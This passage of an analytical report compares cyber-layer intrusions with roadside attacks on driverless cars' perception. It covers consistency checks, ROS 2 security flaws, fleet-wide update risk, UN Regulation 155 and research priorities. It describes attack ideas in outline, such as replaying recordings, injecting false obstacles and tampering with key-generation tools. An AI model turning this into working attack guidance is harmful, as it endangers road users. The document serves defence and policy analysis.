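Extra sensors don't help against an intruder who controls the channel that carries all their data. If a roadside attacker has a 30% chance of fooling each sensor, independently of the others, their chance of fooling three at once is 2.7%. The intruder on the channel can falsify all three sensors' messages as reliably as one.

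Checks against physical law are a little harder to pass, because the false scene has to look possible. But an intruder could replay a genuine recording of an empty road, in which the camera, lidar and radar agree perfectly. The car might detect that the recording doesn't match its own speed, or that the messages are old. In their August study, Haque and colleagues found that Autoware has few checks for old messages.

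The first premise was clearly true of the research in 2022, but it is less certain now that researchers also work on random sensor timing, stronger models and monitors for the planner. The second premise follows from how a comparison works. The third is the weakest, because most break-ins give an attacker control of only part of the system. An intruder who controls only the camera's driver software is much like a roadside attacker with perfect aim, and the lidar data can still conflict with the false image.

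A consistency check protects against intrusion as long as the checking program and at least one of its sources are beyond the intruder's reach. Engineers can arrange this by running the check on a separate computer that receives data directly from a sensor. If the check runs beside the perception software and reads the same messages, one break-in may compromise both.

Conversely, security measures inside the car don't detect a false scene. A digital signature can prove that an image came from the car's own camera, but not that the STOP sign in the image is genuine. Progress on signatures and access control therefore doesn't protect the car from a misleading poster at the roadside.

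### Whether ordinary computer security is enough

Software engineers' existing knowledge of how to keep intruders out may not be enough to protect driving AI without special research. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues call industry practice against false CAN messages, GPS spoofing, and attacks on radar and lidar "relatively mature", but they make the claim in passing, in a review of camera systems, and it seems too generous. In 2025, researchers hid a pedestrian from two newer lidars at 60 km/h.

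Signed updates, secure boot and hardware login keys are mature methods that would have stopped several of the attacks on ordinary cars, but companies don't always use them. Two carmakers had left a default administrator password on their login servers, and ROS 2's security features are off unless the operator sets them up.

Protection can also fail when it is configured correctly. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of security in walking robots that run ROS, describes tampered versions of the tool that creates ROS 2's security keys. These secretly sent new keys to the attacker, who could then impersonate a legitimate program. *SoK: Cybersecurity Assessment of Humanoid Ecosystem* (2025), a similar survey of humanoid robots, cites a flaw in the encryption of ROS 2's message system that lets an attacker replay old messages even when security is on.

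Ordinary security measures also do little to check whether the content of a valid message is true. Haque and colleagues' threat model includes a compromised program that sends correctly formatted messages with harmful content, such as outdated or inconsistent values. They found 482 possible paths in Autoware from an outside input to a safety-relevant output. The analysis was approximate, and some of the paths may not be usable in practice. An engineer has to understand driving as well as computer security to decide which values on those paths are dangerous.

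The objection is therefore mostly right about preventing the first break-in, which depends more on companies applying known methods than on researchers inventing new ones. It is weaker about what happens after a break-in.

### Intruders who can reach the brakes

Another objection is that an intruder who can command the brakes has no reason to deceive the AI. The Jeep attack supports this, since the researchers sent messages directly to the brakes and steering. Better protection for the object list would not stop an attacker with that much access.

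Many intruders would have less access. A car can separate its driving computer from the entertainment system, and its control units may reject an extreme command. Many of the paths that Haque and colleagues found in Autoware lead to the programs that choose which command reaches the vehicle. A forged brake command that arrives there may conflict with the planner's command. If the attacker inserts a false obstacle instead, the planner issues a genuine brake command, and nothing about that command would cause a later program to reject it.

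Deceiving the AI is also easier to hide than sending false commands. An investigator who finds a brake message that the planner never sent has strong evidence of an intrusion, while a false obstacle in one module's output looks much like the detection errors that happen every day. An attacker who has reached only the map server can't send brake commands, but may be able to move a lane line in the map.

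It makes sense for defenders to separate the networks and set limits in the control units first, because research on false object lists matters little in a car whose brakes accept commands from anyone.

### Whether more papers make cars safer

The small number of papers on cyber-layer attacks doesn't show how dangerous those attacks are. Computed patterns on surfaces are the most studied kind of attack, yet most of the hiding attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on production cars failed. A large literature had overstated the danger of those particular patterns. The small literature on cyber-layer attacks could likewise understate or overstate their danger.

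Published defences aren't necessarily used in vehicles either. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), a survey of practitioners, reports that many of them found adversarial training too demanding because of the computing power it needs and the delay it can add. About 26% of the follow-up responses raised concerns about attacks, and 84% of the people who raised them did academic work. The researchers conclude that industry worries less. The percentages are consistent with 16 academics among 19 people, a small group, and the conclusion holds only if academics made up clearly less than 84% of everyone who answered.

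Researchers' attacks on the Jeep, the Tesla Model S and the Volkswagen ID.4 all led to repairs, and each demonstrated a flaw in a product that a company could fix. This suggests that funders should care less about the number of cyber-layer papers than about whether researchers can test real systems and report flaws to someone able to fix them.

### One place or the whole fleet

Cyber-layer attacks are most worrying because of their reach. A false update could affect every car a company operates, while a sticker affects the cars that pass it. The figures in this table are invented to illustrate the comparison. They assume a fleet of 20,000 cars and an attacker who has already set up the attack.

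| Attack | Passes or cars exposed | Share affected | Total affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser at the roadside for an hour | 16 | 1 in 2 | 8 |
| Sticker at one junction for two days | 600 | 1 in 10 | 60 |
| Stickers at 20 junctions for two days | 12,000 | 1 in 10 | 1,200 |
| False update to the whole fleet | 20,000 | All | 20,000 |
| False update, stopped after a first wave of 1% | 200 | All | 200 |

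Placing a sticker is easy, while breaking into an update system is hard, so the comparison also needs the chance s that an intrusion succeeds. An attempted intrusion affects 20,000·s cars on average, compared with 60 for one sticker. On these figures, the intrusion is the larger threat if s is above 0.3%. Compared with stickers at 20 junctions, it is the larger threat only if s is above 6%.

If the company sends each update to 1% of the fleet first and notices the problem in time, s would have to be 30% to match one sticker. Even an intrusion that always succeeded could not match 20 stickers. A small first wave can reduce the danger as much as greatly improving the server's security. But this protection applies only to updates, so a false map or a command to all cars needs a separate limit.

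The calculation leaves out the kind of harm and its timing, both of which make the intrusion look worse than the totals do. A car fooled by a false STOP sign usually stops, while a false update could in principle make a car do anything its software controls. Sixty cars that stop for no reason over two days are a nuisance, but hundreds that stop in the same minute could block ambulances.

Nobody has published an estimate of s for a robotaxi company. Researchers have broken into carmakers' servers several times, but they rarely report failed attempts, and those servers could send only a few commands. The case for more cyber-layer research therefore rests on a potentially large effect whose probability is unknown.

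Formal risk scores can hide this difference in reach. *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (Wong Paz, Balan and colleagues, 2025) rates 42 threats by averaging five scores, one of them for the number of people affected. Six threats tie for the highest average, 3.8, including adversarial images, GPS spoofing and a breach of cloud data. All three received a 4 for people affected, although an adversarial sticker affects one place and a cloud service may serve every car. The team assigned the scores by its own judgement and did not check them against incidents. Even with better scores, the number of people affected would count for only a fifth of the average.

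### What the rules require

UN Regulation No. 155 is the main binding rule on vehicle cyber security. It applies in countries that approve each vehicle type before sale under a UN agreement, including EU members, the United Kingdom and Japan. According to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide by the automotive security vendor VicOne, the regulation has covered all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026.

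UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025, consolidated text) sets two conditions for approval. First, the manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for at most three years, for a cyber security management system that covers development, production and the years when the cars are on the road. Second, for each vehicle type, it must assess the risks, including those from suppliers and connected outside systems, and protect the vehicle against them. The manufacturer must also keep monitoring its cars for attacks, log data that investigators can use, and deal with threats "within a reasonable timeframe", which the text does not define in days.

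The regulation covers some kinds of attack better than others. Break-ins through a server or an update are clearly within its scope, and its annex lists such threats. It partly covers sensor attacks. The annex mentions false satellite signals and a magnet held near a gearbox sensor, and GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists a 2024 amendment that improved the explanations of spoofing threats.

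It is unclear whether the regulation covers stickers on road signs. It defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and a sticker leaves every component working as designed. An approval authority could reply that the regulation defines a threat broadly, as any potential cause of an unwanted incident that may do harm. ISO 21448, the international safety standard for the limits of sensors and algorithms, doesn't settle the question, because it leaves cyber security threats to other standards. A maker could therefore treat adversarial patches as outside the scope of both documents.

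The research shortage can affect which attacks authorities test for. The authority or its technical service checks the maker's documents and tests a vehicle by sampling, focusing on the risks the maker assessed as high. If little has been published on attacks through map updates or remote operators, a maker has less reason to rate them as high, and the tests are less likely to include them. Authorities may also test other risks, so a well-informed authority can correct for this.

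| Rule | Physical-world attacks | Sensor attacks | Cyber-layer attacks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Unclear | Some, such as false satellite signals | Yes | Binding where countries apply it |
| UN Regulation 156 | No | No | Software updates only | Binding where countries apply it |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Only if the maker includes them | If the maker identifies them | Yes | Voluntary standard from 2021 |
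| US safety regulator's guidance | Yes, including altered road signs | Yes | Yes | Voluntary, last revised in 2022 |
| US Commerce Department rule | No | No | Only by the origin of software and hardware | Binding, issued in January 2025 |
| China's GB 44495 | No specific test | Limited | Yes | Mandatory for new types since January 2026 |

UN Regulation 156 requires a similar certificate for the maker's software update system, and the maker must protect updates against tampering. ISO/SAE 21434 describes how engineers should find threats, estimate how easy and harmful each would be, and treat the risk, but it doesn't prescribe particular technology. VicOne says makers widely use it to meet Regulation 155.

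In the United States, makers certify their own cars, and as of 2025 no federal safety standard dealt specifically with cyber security. In voluntary guidance published in 2022, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration advised makers to consider altered road signs, lidar and radar spoofing, and camera blinding. The guidance therefore covers roadside attacks more explicitly than the binding UN regulation. Makers must still recall cars with safety defects. A Commerce Department rule bans connectivity and automated driving software with certain links to China or Russia from model year 2027, and connectivity hardware with such links from model year 2030. The rule may keep out a hostile supplier, but it doesn't require the remaining software to be secure.

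China has its own mandatory standards, GB 44495 for vehicle cyber security and GB 44496 for software updates. They resemble the two UN regulations but include more specific technical requirements and test methods. Vehicle types already approved have until January 2028 to comply.

The UN rules are still changing. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026), a UN working party adopted a draft in September 2026 that clarifies the scope of Regulation 155, and sent it for a March 2027 vote. It also adopted guidance on vehicles that another company converts after the original approval. As proposed in July, a conversion would need new approval unless the maker had clear evidence that the old one remained valid. This could matter for companies that build robotaxis by adding a driving system to another maker's car.

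A separate proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155 and R156* (2026), would require the same authority to approve a vehicle and certify its maker's systems. The working party has also prepared a draft regulation on automated driving systems, numbered 185. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the final version, dated June 2026, changed the requirements for recording data and for fallback, meaning what the system does when it can't continue normally. Fallback rules are directly relevant to events like the Wuhan stoppage, whether or not an attacker is involved.

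### What to fund or test first

The evidence allows three readings of the shortage, and each leads to a different first step.

| Reading | First step | Result that would change the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary security covers most of the risk, and companies apply it unevenly | Audit passwords, signing keys, build tools and repair times | The audit finds few faults, but testers still get in |
| Driverless fleets have serious weaknesses that nobody outside has tested | Attack the map, operator and update links with the company's permission | Testers get in but can't affect how the cars drive |
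| Roadside attacks are the more likely danger | Test false signs and objects on complete cars with all their sensors | The complete cars ignore nearly all of them |

The first reading has the most direct support, because known cases involved default passwords and unprotected accounts. An audit is also the cheapest of the three steps, and a company can begin one without waiting for new research. A regulator can help define "a reasonable timeframe" by publishing how long makers take to repair reported flaws.

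The second reading is plausible but largely untested, and outsiders can't test it without a fleet operator's help. Public money would do most good if it paid for independent testers and gave them legal access to a copy of the operator's servers and a few cars on a closed site. Funding another set of adversarial patches for a public detector would add less. Fleet operators should meanwhile limit how many cars one update, map change or account can affect. These limits help under the first two readings, and they also contain the damage from honest mistakes such as Rivian's faulty update in 2023.

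Under the third reading, defenders should give priority to false signs and ghost objects, since attacks that hide real objects have mostly failed against production cars. Testers should measure whether the car brakes or swerves with tracking, sensor fusion and the map active. Carmakers that already run such safety tests could add attacks to them at modest cost.

A simulator experiment would help to choose between the readings. A team could run a complete driving system, give an attacker control of one module at a time, and count the modules from which the attacker can cause a collision despite every check. Apollo and Autoware are free, so university teams could start now, and fleet operators could repeat the test on their own software. If only one or two modules are dangerous, engineers can move them to a separate computer and guard them closely. If most are, the checks depend too heavily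 on one another, and engineers should separate them before doing any further work on patches.
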